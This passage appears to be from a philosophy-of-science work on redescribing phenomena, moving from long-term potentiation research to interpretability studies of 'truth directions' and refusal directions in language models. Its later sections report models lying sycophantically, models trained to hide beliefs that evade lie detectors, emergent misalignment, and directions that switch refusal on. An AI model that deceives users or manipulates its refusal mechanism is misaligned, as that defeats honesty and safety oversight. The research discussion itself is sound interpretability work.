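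According to the mechanists' argument, researchers should have split LTP in two at this point, but they waited. In 1993 Bliss and Graham Collingridge wrote that any distinction between phases had to be tentative because nobody had clearly defined how the phases were related. Researchers went on to compare what starts each phase and how long it lasts. In 1998 Emily Huang argued that the phases differ in both respects but suggested describing LTP as a single phenomenon that changes over time.

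Bliss, Collingridge and colleagues (2018), in *Long-term potentiation in the hippocampus*, replied that duration can't separate the two phases because the early phase varies too much in length. They proposed distinguishing LTP1 from LTP2 by the timing, and perhaps the strength, of the stimulation that triggers them. They also thought this distinction might explain why experiments on LTP's mechanisms had given conflicting results. They were using a better description to sort out the mechanisms, which is the reverse of what the mechanists' argument recommends.

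The second mismatch appeared when researchers found similar strengthening at other synapses, some of which did not need NMDA receptors. This time many researchers did divide LTP into different kinds. In 2004 Robert Malenka and Mark Bear wrote that LTP is not a single phenomenon, and that researchers had to specify which synapses they were studying and how they triggered the effect. Others found that the amount of strengthening differed too. In 2008 Dimitri Kullmann and Karri Lamsa pointed out that the stimulation that triggers NMDA-dependent LTP prevents some other kinds of strengthening. No single description of what triggers and what prevents strengthening could therefore be correct for both NMDA-dependent LTP and these other kinds.

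Colaço sees the same reasoning in both episodes. Discovering different mechanisms made researchers suspicious of their description, and they then looked for differences in features and conditions. They found clear differences at different synapses, but they are still arguing about how the two phases differ.

Sullivan tells part of this history differently. From 1986 onward, experiments showed that mossy fiber synapses, also in the hippocampus, can undergo LTP without NMDA receptors. She says this discovery prompted researchers to split hippocampal LTP into NMDA-dependent and NMDA-independent kinds, much as the mechanists argue they should. The names support her account, since they refer to a part of the mechanism and not to a trigger or a duration.

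This episode also makes it harder to separate evidence about mechanisms from evidence about conditions. Researchers learned what the NMDA receptor does by using drugs that block it. The drugs prevented strengthening at some synapses but not at the mossy fiber synapses. That is evidence that the mechanisms differ, but anything that prevents a phenomenon is also an inhibiting condition, so by Colaço's standard the drug experiments could justify a split. The same is true of H.M.'s surgery, which blocked one kind of memory and spared another. Researchers often learn that two mechanisms are distinct by disrupting one without affecting the other, which also reveals a difference in conditions.

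Colaço could reply that a laboratory drug is not a condition that matters to someone who wants to know how synapses change in a living animal. This is reasonable, but it means that only some differences in conditions justify a new description, and that researchers' interests help determine which ones.

### The mechanists' reply

Mechanists can also object that Colaço attacks a rule they don't hold. He quotes Craver as saying that the discovery of separate mechanisms "mandates splitting kinds." In context, Craver is describing a common assumption among neuroscientists, which he goes on to restrict.

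One of Craver's examples is a person's two kidneys. They are separate mechanisms, because a disease can destroy one and leave the other working. Nobody concludes that there are two kinds of blood filtering, since both kidneys do the same thing in the same circumstances. Craver therefore thinks researchers should split a phenomenon only if they can also distinguish the two halves by something other than their mechanisms, such as what triggers them, what role they play or how they originated.

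He adds a restriction to answer an argument by the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran. A circle looks larger when small circles surround it than when large ones do. In a 1995 experiment, people reaching for a disc in the middle of such a display opened their fingers by the right amount even though they misjudged its size by eye. Ramachandran also described a woman known as DF, who could not recognize objects by their shape after carbon monoxide damaged her brain but could still put a letter through a mail slot without error. Ramachandran concluded that separate systems recognize objects and guide the hand, and that the single self is therefore an illusion. Later experiments cast doubt on the disc result, but the argument could be made with other examples.

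The two visual systems differ in what triggers them, what they do and when they evolved, so the kidney restriction does not block Ramachandran's argument. Craver replies that a self, like a mouse, is an entity with many abilities. When biologists learned that a mouse contains countless mechanisms, they did not decide that it was several kinds of thing. In his view, researchers may split an activity such as remembering when they find separate mechanisms for it, but they should not split the entity that performs it.

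With these restrictions, the two sides are much closer than they appear, because both want evidence about triggers and effects before researchers split a phenomenon. They can still disagree about whether the mechanism adds any support of its own. It can, because researchers never test every condition. Suppose two abilities have different triggers in every test a psychologist has run. If she learns how the mechanism behind each one starts, she has a reason to expect the difference to continue in new tests. For example, a researcher who knows that the NMDA receptor opens only in an active cell can predict that NMDA-dependent LTP will fail in an inactive cell, while other kinds of LTP might not.

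Colaço says that facts about a mechanism could justify redescribing a phenomenon if researchers showed independently that the way the mechanism starts, or what it produces, conflicts with the existing description. He thinks researchers seldom have such facts. That is probably true early on, when they know little more than that two mechanisms exist, and less true in a field that has studied its molecules for decades.

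### Descriptions that have not settled

The argument so far depends on researchers having a clear description of the phenomenon to compare with a mechanism. Feest (2017) thinks, in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, that psychologists often lack one. They study memory or attention partly because they are unsure what it includes. She calls such objects of research "epistemically blurry."

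Her example is working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it. In 1956 George Miller estimated that it holds about seven items, and in 2000 Nelson Cowan argued for about four. Its capacity is hard to measure because people combine items into groups, or chunks. Someone who remembers the letters FBICIAIRSNSA has remembered twelve items if each letter counts as one, but only four if she has stored the names of four American agencies. To measure capacity, psychologists have to know how people group things, and one critic suspected that Cowan had assumed his own theory of grouping to do so. Researchers therefore can't finish describing working memory before they start on its mechanism, because measuring its capacity requires assumptions about the process behind it.

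In 2011 Feest described how researchers stabilize a phenomenon by fitting the patterns in their data to the hidden regularities they think explain those patterns. In the process, they may discover that the patterns they started with were a poor guide to what they wanted to study.

Sullivan doubts that LTP researchers have achieved this kind of stability. While working in a neurobiology laboratory, she noticed that researchers produced LTP with many different patterns of stimulation. In a 2009 paper, she showed that one enzyme pathway's response depended on the pattern. By 2004 there were more than 6,000 papers on LTP, based on different animals and synapses, and on both living brains and slices of tissue. Treating every combination as a separate phenomenon would have been unworkable, so review articles grouped results together to make general claims. In 1999, for instance, Malenka and Roger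 Nicoll limited a review to one type of synapse and to the findings they considered compelling.

These were sensible decisions, but they make it harder to claim that researchers found two mechanisms for one phenomenon. Two laboratories that reported different mechanisms for LTP may have been studying different things from the start.

### Finding no mechanism

This debate is mostly about researchers who expect one mechanism and find two. A researcher who finds two knows that her method can detect at least some of the system's mechanisms. Finding none is weaker evidence against a description than finding two because, as in Lashley's search, the method may have missed the mechanism.

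Another example is the search for the synaptic strengthening that Hebb had predicted. In the 1950s and 1960s, before the discovery of long-term potentiation, researchers tried to produce it in the spinal cord and elsewhere, with limited success. It would have been a mistake to redescribe learning because of these results. Lømo found a suitable synapse in 1966 while studying the physiology of the hippocampus.

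Finding no mechanism also helps researchers less in writing a new description than finding two does. Two mechanisms suggest where to divide the phenomenon and what differences to look for. Researchers who find none may have just as much reason to doubt the old description, but no indication of what should replace it.

### Changing the target without noticing

Colaço, in *The Problem of Explaining Shifting Targets*, examines unnoticed target shifts, which he says occur when three conditions hold:

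- Someone sets out to explain a particular thing.
- In the course of explaining it, they switch to a target that is manifestly different, so that evidence for a claim about one need not be evidence for a claim about the other.
- They do not recognize the difference, and treat their explanation as an explanation of the original target.

One of his cases comes from the philosopher Helen Longino. Twentieth-century scientists wanted to know why men were, as they believed, more aggressive than women. They used "aggression" to cover assertiveness, independence and intelligence as well as fighting, and they connected it with men's and women's social roles. A largely separate group of scientists changed the levels of sex hormones in rodents and observed how much the animals fought in their cages. Rodents with more androgens, the hormones more plentiful in males, fought more. The first group then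 used these results to explain the supposed differences between men and women.

Critics were willing to accept that hormones affect how much rodents fight. But nobody had shown that fighting in a cage has anything to do with independence or intelligence in people, so the experiments supported a claim about rodents but not the original one. Better experiments of the same kind would not have exposed the mistake, because it was not in the evidence about rodents. The mistake also made science appear to support a view of social roles that the theorists already held.

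Colaço calls this only a candidate case, because it is unclear which features the theorists would have called essential if asked. If they had said they only ever meant fighting, they might not have changed the target, but they would also have had no explanation of social roles.

### Changing the target to save an explanation

People can also change a description to protect an idea from counterexamples. The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave an example in *Proofs and Refutations*, a dialogue about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to one theorem, a polyhedron's number of corners minus its number of edges plus its number of faces is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One character responds by redefining "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos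 called monster-barring. Anyone who is free to do this whenever a counterexample appears can make the theorem impossible to refute.

In 1970 Lakatos proposed a test for revisions of scientific theories. A revision is ad hoc if it only accommodates known results that conflicted with the theory. A good revision also makes new predictions, and researchers confirm at least some of them. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory gave it, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that position. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier predicted another planet, Vulcan, but nobody confirmed that it existed, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

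The same test applies to descriptions of phenomena, because a description specifies conditions under which something should happen. Thelen's redescription of infant stepping passes, because it correctly implies that extra weight on the legs will reduce stepping. A redescription of memory transfer fails when its supporters say only that some unknown condition must have been missing from the unsuccessful experiments.

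Research on LTP provides a less obvious case. By 2003 the idea that different patterns of stimulation produce different kinds of LTP had become popular. Sullivan quotes Malenka's remark that people often used it as "a polite explanation for discrepancy in results" between research groups. If two laboratories disagree and each says it has its own kind of LTP, both can be right without having predicted anything. They could test the idea by exchanging stimulation patterns. If the pattern makes the difference, each laboratory should then get the other's result. If each keeps getting its old result, the discrepancy probably comes from the equipment, the animals or the analysis.

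Researchers can't use Lakatos's test to decide when to give up on a theory. He allowed scientists to continue with a theory that had stopped producing successful predictions, as long as they were honest about its record, because it might recover. They also can't use the test to determine whether they are still explaining what they first asked about. Someone who redescribes human aggression as fighting among caged rodents can make many new and correct predictions about rodents without explaining human aggression.

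## Truth in language models

Researchers hoped to find one direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, regardless of topic or wording. It would let people check a model's claims on matters nobody had verified, and notice when the model produced a statement that its own activations marked as false. The researchers found directions that work very well on some kinds of statement and badly on others. Some of them now doubt that "true" is the right word for what these directions track.

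### The first truth directions

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction without telling their probe which statements were true. They used pairs of sentences that contradict each other, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France." The probe gives the two sentences probabilities *a* and *b* of being true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the penalty that training tries to reduce, which for each pair is:

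(1 − *a* − *b*)² + (the smaller of *a* and *b*)²

A probe that answers 0.5 and 0.5 pays 0.25, and a probe that answers 1 and 0 pays nothing.

A year later, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labeled statements and a simpler method. They defined the truth direction as the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones. Directions computed from one of their datasets also distinguished true statements from false ones well in the others. When they shifted activations along the direction, the model became more likely to label a false statement as true, which suggested that the network used the direction.

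The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that probes for many properties besides truth would also minimize Burns's penalty. For example, if most Westerners believe exactly one sentence in each pair, a probe for "most Westerners believe this" also incurs no penalty. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that for any probe of this kind, there is another probe that classifies the sentences arbitrarily and has the same penalty. They also found that the method fails to reveal what a model knows when the most prominent difference between the sentences is something other than truth.

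Using labeled data does not remove the problem. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on labeled statements, none of which contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added sentences with "not," the probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, which is about as good as guessing.

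### Why the probes failed on "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) worked out the cause in *Truth is Universal*. They recorded the activations of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on statements about six topics and on their negations. After subtracting the average for each topic, they could approximate every activation with two vectors. The first, *g*, is added for true statements and subtracted for false ones, whether or not the statement is negated. The second, *p*, follows the same rule for affirmative statements, but its signs are reversed for negated ones.

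Suppose that *g* and *p* are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 1.2, so that *g* = (1, 0) and *p* = (0, 1.2).

| Statement | Activation | Score along *g* + *p* | Score along *g* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France (true) | *g* + *p* = (1, 1.2) | 2.44 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −*g* − *p* = (−1, −1.2) | −2.44 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | *g* − *p* = (1, −1.2) | −0.44 | 1 |
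| Paris is not in France (false) | −*g* + *p* = (−1, 1.2) | 0.44 | −1 |

If a researcher trains a probe on affirmative statements only, the training data contain nothing like the bottom two rows. By Marks and Tegmark's method, the direction is (*g* + *p*) − (−*g* − *p*) = 2(*g* + *p*), which points along *g* + *p*. A true negated statement then scores

(*g* − *p*) · (*g* + *p*) = |*g*|² − |*p*|² = 1 − 1.44 = −0.44

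and since a negative score means "false," the probe gets it wrong. It also calls the false negated statement true.

Training on all four kinds of statement fixes this. The average true activation is then *g* and the average false one is −*g*, because *p* cancels out, so a probe along *g* classifies every row correctly.

### A second axis or a new description?

The failure on negation is a poor reason to redescribe the target. The same statements still count as true, and *g* separates them from the false ones in every row. The fault was in the method, because the researchers had trained their probe on too narrow a set of sentences. Adding *p* to the account leaves the description of the target unchanged, just as replacing zymase with a chain of enzymes left the description of fermentation unchanged.

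The vector *p* itself needs a careful description. In the table it points the same way for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France," and the opposite way for both sentences about Spain. So its direction depends on whether Paris goes with the country named, and does not change when "not" is added. Perhaps the network has matched the city with its country at this stage but has not yet processed the "not." Or perhaps *p* only reflects how often the two names appear together in text.

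Evidence from different layers fits the idea of an unfinished computation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured how much of the truth-related variation in a similar Llama model each vector accounts for. At layer 7, *p* accounts for about 38 percent and *g* for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounts for about 33 percent. In the middle layers, *g* accounts for the larger share and *p*'s share shrinks.

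These shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of the vectors, so the formula |*g*|² − |*p*|² predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements will get negated ones backward in early layers, do little better than guess around layer 12, and succeed later. Researchers usually report probe results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that gets every pair backward gives 0. Poulis and colleagues found an AUROC near 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10, but by the middle layers the same kind of probe handled them well. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than how models represent truth in general.

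Bürger and colleagues also found that comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" vary along *g* but not along *p*, which supports treating *g* as the more general of the two. But after they removed both vectors from the activations, they could still train a probe to tell true statements about cities from false ones, so some signs of truth are specific to a topic.

### How far one direction reaches

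Other failures don't involve negation. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes 2025 work in which Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as recalling different facts, but not between tasks that need different skills. They concluded that language models encode several notions of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by comparing models of different ability. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, the weakest model, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the strongest. Bao and colleagues think that consistent truth directions appear only in capable models, and that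 earlier failures were due more to the models than to the probes. However, they used a lenient standard, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success. They also probed each model at only one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that layer was at about the depth where Poulis and colleagues found *g* and *p* evenly balanced, so the mixed result may reflect the choice of layer more than the model's ability.

The same group tested whether probes trained on plain statements also work on answers to questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B produce 20 answers to each of a set of trivia questions, and about 55 percent of the answers were correct. When they kept only the 80 percent of answers that a probe classified as true, accuracy rose to 64 percent. This is useful evidence that the probe transfers from statements to answers, but it is far from a general truth detector, since 36 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong.

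Poulis and colleagues found clearer limits when they made statements harder to check. In one task the model read sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82 on it, while one trained on the same kind of sentence with only two cities reached 0.57. The probe from the easier task therefore missed information that was present in the model. For sums with three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even a probe trained on such sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. The model may not have worked out the answer by the end of the sentence, in which case there was nothing for a probe to find.

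Poulis and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions by presenting some statements alone and others after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular in the early and middle layers. Yet the question sometimes helped, raising the score of a probe trained on one-step sums from 0.96 to 1.0 on simple factual statements. Their largest model had only 9 billion parameters, and their harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the drop.

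The widest comparison comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected five kinds of truth, mostly using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to test them:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (whether a conclusion follows)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

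Probes scored above 0.95 within each kind, and a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. The probes failed on two kinds of lying, scoring about 0.55.

One was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and favored a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. The probes seem to fail here partly because of the additional training that turns a model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before that training and 0.62 after.

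The other test began with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user would then expect falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as the lies. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would get every pair backward and score 0, while one that tracked what the user expects would score 1. The probes scored near 0.55, which means they had largely stopped separating true statements from false ones. This is a failure, but a high score would have been stronger evidence against a truth direction.

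Ying and colleagues' main result is that a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, which they take as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones. But to do well, the probe has to score true statements high in most datasets and low in the one about dishonesty. Something like "the speaker is saying what the situation calls for" describes its target better than "true" does. Ying and colleagues built the dishonesty dataset to separate truth from expectation, so they knew the difference, but their conclusion uses "truth" for both.

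### Four things a direction might track

A direction that separates true from false in ordinary tests could be tracking several things that usually go together. The likeliest are the truth of the statement, the model's belief, what the context treats as correct, and an intent to deceive. They come apart in unusual cases:

| Case | True? | Believed? | Correct in context? | Meant to deceive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
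| A model repeats an error it learned in training | no | yes | yes | no |
| A user declares "opposite day," and the model answers that sound travels through a vacuum | no | no | yes | no |
| A model playing an estate agent hides termites that its prompt mentions | no | no | unclear | yes |

The last case is unclear because "correct in context" can mean true in the situation described, where there are termites, or appropriate to the role, which calls for denying them.

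Truth cannot be the whole description, because it is a relation between a statement and the world. If a country gets a new president after a model finishes training, the sentence naming the old president becomes false but still produces the same activations. A network can at most encode something that tracks truth, and only for statements whose truth it can infer from its training or prompt. The original target, a direction that works "whatever the subject," therefore needs this limit from the start. For statements within the limit, "tracks truth" is a fair description of how *g* behaves on simple facts, and it may be enough for someone who wants to filter out wrong answers, but it does not describe what the network does with the information.

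### Testing for belief

Belief is a better candidate for something inside a model, because beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that a representation should meet before researchers call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings of the same claim.
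- **Uniformity:** researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, in determining what to output.

All four come in degrees. The third is partly for convenience, since researchers would have little use for a representation they had to read differently for every subject.

Truth directions do well on accuracy for simple facts. They do fairly well on coherence when the training data include negations, though Bürger and colleagues' probe correctly classified only about 75 percent of statements with "and" or "or". Results on uniformity are mixed, as the counting tasks show.

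Evidence on whether models use these directions is also mixed. Besides Marks and Tegmark's intervention, Schouten and colleagues report one in which the model read a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water," and then a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet." Moving the premise's activation along a truth direction changed the hypothesis's position along it, so the model seems to use the direction when it draws inferences. Ying and colleagues steered a smaller Llama model along their general direction and along several specific ones, and measured the odds of right answers over wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. Steering along the specific directions raised those odds by about 5 percent on average, while steering along the general one lowered them by about 7 percent.

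It is also hard to tell a model's beliefs from common opinion. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts, because models learn by imitating text that people wrote. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied false claims that historical figures would have accepted, such as Darwin-era claims about a luminiferous aether that carries light. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, these claims scored 0.43 in a model trained to play the figures. That training had raised the score by only 0.05, so it must have been about 0.38 before. The probe may therefore partly measure how often people have asserted something.

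Sturgeon and colleagues mainly asked whether a model that plays a character comes to believe what the character says. They compared three kinds of training on Llama 3.3 70B. One used examples of a historical figure answering questions. Another, called character training, also trained the model on a written account of the figure's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that figure. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. They then tested whether the model would defend a false claim when challenged, and whether it would reason from that claim when answering other questions.

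| Training | Shift toward "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play examples | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the last row used different claims and its largest shift was for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse those who committed them. Still, the first row is what one would expect if a truth direction tracked belief and the model were only acting. The second row is harder to explain this way, because after character training the model defended false claims about as stubbornly as the misaligned model did, but the probe shifted less than half as far. Either the model was acting very persistently, or the probe misses part of what makes it hold on to a claim.

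### Correct in the conversation

A truth direction can reverse during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B. They found a direction that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" After they inserted a short exchange in which a user declares that it is opposite day, the wrong answers scored higher on this direction than the right ones.

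This suggested that the direction they had found represented the answer the situation calls for. So they added opposite-day questions to the training data, with the correct answers still labeled correct, to find a direction that stays the same when the model is supposed to say the opposite.

The new direction also reversed in other circumstances. Lampinen and colleagues gave the model the script of a conversation in which an AI talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The model answered 78 percent of questions about such claims correctly before the conversation and none afterward, and the direction flipped for these questions. For general science questions, accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 percent, and the direction hardly changed. In another script, two AIs argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores swung back and forth depending on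 which side the model was playing.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a truth direction fails the standard of uniformity if it reverses with the subject matter, because researchers then have to decode it differently. After the chakra conversation, researchers who read the direction as "true" would have to reverse its sign for chakras but not for physics. They would not have to reverse it at all if they read it as "correct according to the role the model is playing". This restored uniformity is the best argument for redescribing the target. The new description also makes sense of the opposite-day results. A person who says the opposite of what they think still knows the truth, while a person who sincerely preaches about chakras believes the claims, and the second direction seems to reflect this difference.

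But the new description has to be more specific than "what the context treats as correct." The direction changed very little after a science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, even though the story presents its events as real. And if researchers can call anything a direction tracks "correct in context," no result could count against the description. They need to work out what the role implies without using the probe, for example from the model's own answers, as Lampinen and colleagues could do with the chakra questions.

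Lampinen and colleagues also did not test whether the network uses these directions to produce its answers. In separate experiments, steering could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so pushing toward "true" may not have the same effect later as it does early on.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that telling a model to play Darwin changed its answers but barely changed its truth scores. The two groups used different models. They also read activations at different places, but Sturgeon's group got similar results when they placed the statements in the model's own turn. The results more likely differ because a description of a character has less effect than a long conversation in which the model has apparently already made the claims. Running both procedures on one model would test this.

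Irrelevant context can also affect a probe, which should not happen if the probe measures correctness. Schouten and colleagues found that an unrelated premise often changed a probe's score for a hypothesis. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) proposes another description, that the score measures persistence. Tran trained a probe on a model's first answers and then tracked its score as a user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, the score rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one, but also when it stuck to a wrong answer. This pattern did not hold up on new questions in four other models, so it is weak evidence about language models in general.

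### Intent to deceive

Many researchers want truth directions to catch lies, but a model that produces a false statement is not necessarily lying. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, usually in order to mislead, so a lie involves an aim as well as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are just as useful to a model for deceiving as for informing. If a direction tracks belief, a false statement should score low whether the model produces it as a lie or as a line in a play, so the direction could help to detect lies but could not identify them on its own.

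Bürger and colleagues tested their probe on role-playing scenarios like the one with the termites. In the first version of their paper, they reported that it distinguished clear lies from clear truthful replies 95 percent of the time. In the version they presented at a conference later in 2024, they reported 82 percent. In scenarios of this kind, the prompt supplies the facts and the model contradicts them, so a probe for false statements would do well without detecting intent.

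A stricter test needs models whose beliefs researchers can establish independently. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hide beliefs and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning and their behavior on other tasks. Detectors that read activations had improved steadily with model ability across 31 models prompted to lie, but their performance dropped sharply on the 13 trained models. A detector that read the written reasoning still reached 82 percent accuracy, but it had an advantage because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs showed up in that reasoning. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Without a reliable measure of belief, "intent to deceive" is the least well supported of the four descriptions.

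### The case for one general notion

Ying and colleagues give a good reason not to infer from failed transfer that models contain many separate representations of truth. A probe trained on one kind of statement picks up whatever separates true from false in that set, including clues peculiar to it. It may do badly on other kinds even when a general truth direction exists, as when the probe along *g* + *p* failed on negations although *g* was present.

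The angle between two directions can also be misleading. Suppose one probe has the direction (1, 3) and another has (1, −3). Their cosine, which is 1 for parallel directions and −1 for opposite ones, is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if activations vary ten times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, the first has 100 times the variance, and weighting the cosine by variance gives (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. The two probes will sort most statements the same way. In Ying and colleagues' data, the weighted cosine accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the ordinary cosine for only 56 percent. Earlier reports that truth directions for different tasks are almost perpendicular are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed.

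There is also substantial positive evidence. A single direction handles negation in the middle layers, and probes transfer among definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Failures on negation and long sums are not good reasons to give up a general notion of truth, because better training data or a different layer fixes the failures on negation, and the model may not know the answers to the long sums. The reversals in conversation mostly do not affect general science questions. The reversals do require an added condition, that the model is not playing a role in which the claim is correct, much as research on infant stepping added a condition about the weight of the legs.

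Joint training is weaker support because, with thousands of dimensions to choose from, a training procedure can often find one direction that fits many datasets at once, whether or not they have anything in common. A fairer test is to leave a whole kind of statement out of training and see whether the direction still works on it. It does for each of the five kinds of truth, but not for sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues warn that even a very broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

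They also suggest why their general direction worked poorly for steering. It may be a sum of specific directions, and the network may use only the specific ones. Similarly, you can roughly estimate a region's rainfall from the country's average, but the region's crops depend on the rain that falls there. If truth in a language model is like this, a general probe could still help detect false statements, but a researcher looking for the mechanism would have to study the specific directions one at a time.

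## Refusal in language models

Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. The search for a refusal mechanism looked more promising at first than the search for a truth direction, because its first result looked like simple localization. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in each chat model they studied. Researchers have since found many directions with similar effects, and it is no longer clear what the first one represents.

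### Harmfulness and refusal

To compute a refusal direction, researchers usually average a model's activations over harmful requests that it refuses, and subtract the average over harmless requests that it answers. These two groups differ in two ways at once. Suppose that harmfulness adds a vector *h* to the activation and refusing adds a vector *r*. Leaving out what all requests have in common, the averages are:

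| | Refused | Answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | *h* + *r* | *h* |
| Harmless request | *r* | 0 |

The usual method gives *h* + *r*, which combines harmfulness and refusal. Researchers who call this "the refusal direction" may be measuring mostly harmfulness, or they may be measuring mostly refusal when they use it to detect harm. To separate the two, they need harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses, which are less common.

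Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected requests of all four kinds and recorded activations at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds. At the end of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model answered lay near harmful ones that it refused. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so the harmful requests that it answered lay near harmless ones that it answered. Zhao and colleagues report that the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

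Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates can't show that the two directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No." The model normally answers "No." It still did when they added the refusal direction, but it answered "Certainly" when they added the harmfulness direction. They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes how harmful the model takes a request to be, while the refusal direction mostly produces the words of a refusal.

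The experiment supports their conclusion about harmfulness better than their conclusion about refusal, because "No" is a typical word of refusal. If the refusal direction pushes the model toward "No," an answer of "No" will stay the same even if the model's judgment changes. The direction probably does have this effect. Adding it to a request about making a bomb changes the model's usual answer from "Certainly" to "No," and a push toward refusal is unlikely to have made the model judge bombs harmless. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make a better test.

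A reader of the researchers' online summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that a true refusal would mean declining to answer the question at all. The researchers replied that the name "refusal" mainly described the direction's function, and that what it produces may be shallower than a true refusal. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining or have only learned to produce certain words.

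### Many directions with one effect

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a training procedure, rather than a comparison of averages, to find directions that control refusal while having little effect on a model's other behavior. They then looked for regions of such directions, which they call concept cones.

Suppose two perpendicular directions, *a* and *b*, both make a model more likely to refuse. The cone they define contains every mixture with no negative amounts, such as 0.6*a* + 0.8*b*, but not *a* − *b*. It is a refusal cone only if every mixture in it also controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, the weakest mixtures became less effective, but more slowly in larger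 models.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Suppose an activation has two numbers, (2, 1), and the next layer replaces the second number with the sum of both, which is 3. If a researcher sets the first number to zero, the second becomes 1 in the next layer instead of 3, even though the two directions are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence between refusal directions. They then required that intervening on one direction not change how strongly later layers represent the other. Several directions met this requirement, though each new one had a weaker effect than those before. In a small Gemma model, the effects of several such directions added up, which suggests that they do not all work through the same mechanism.

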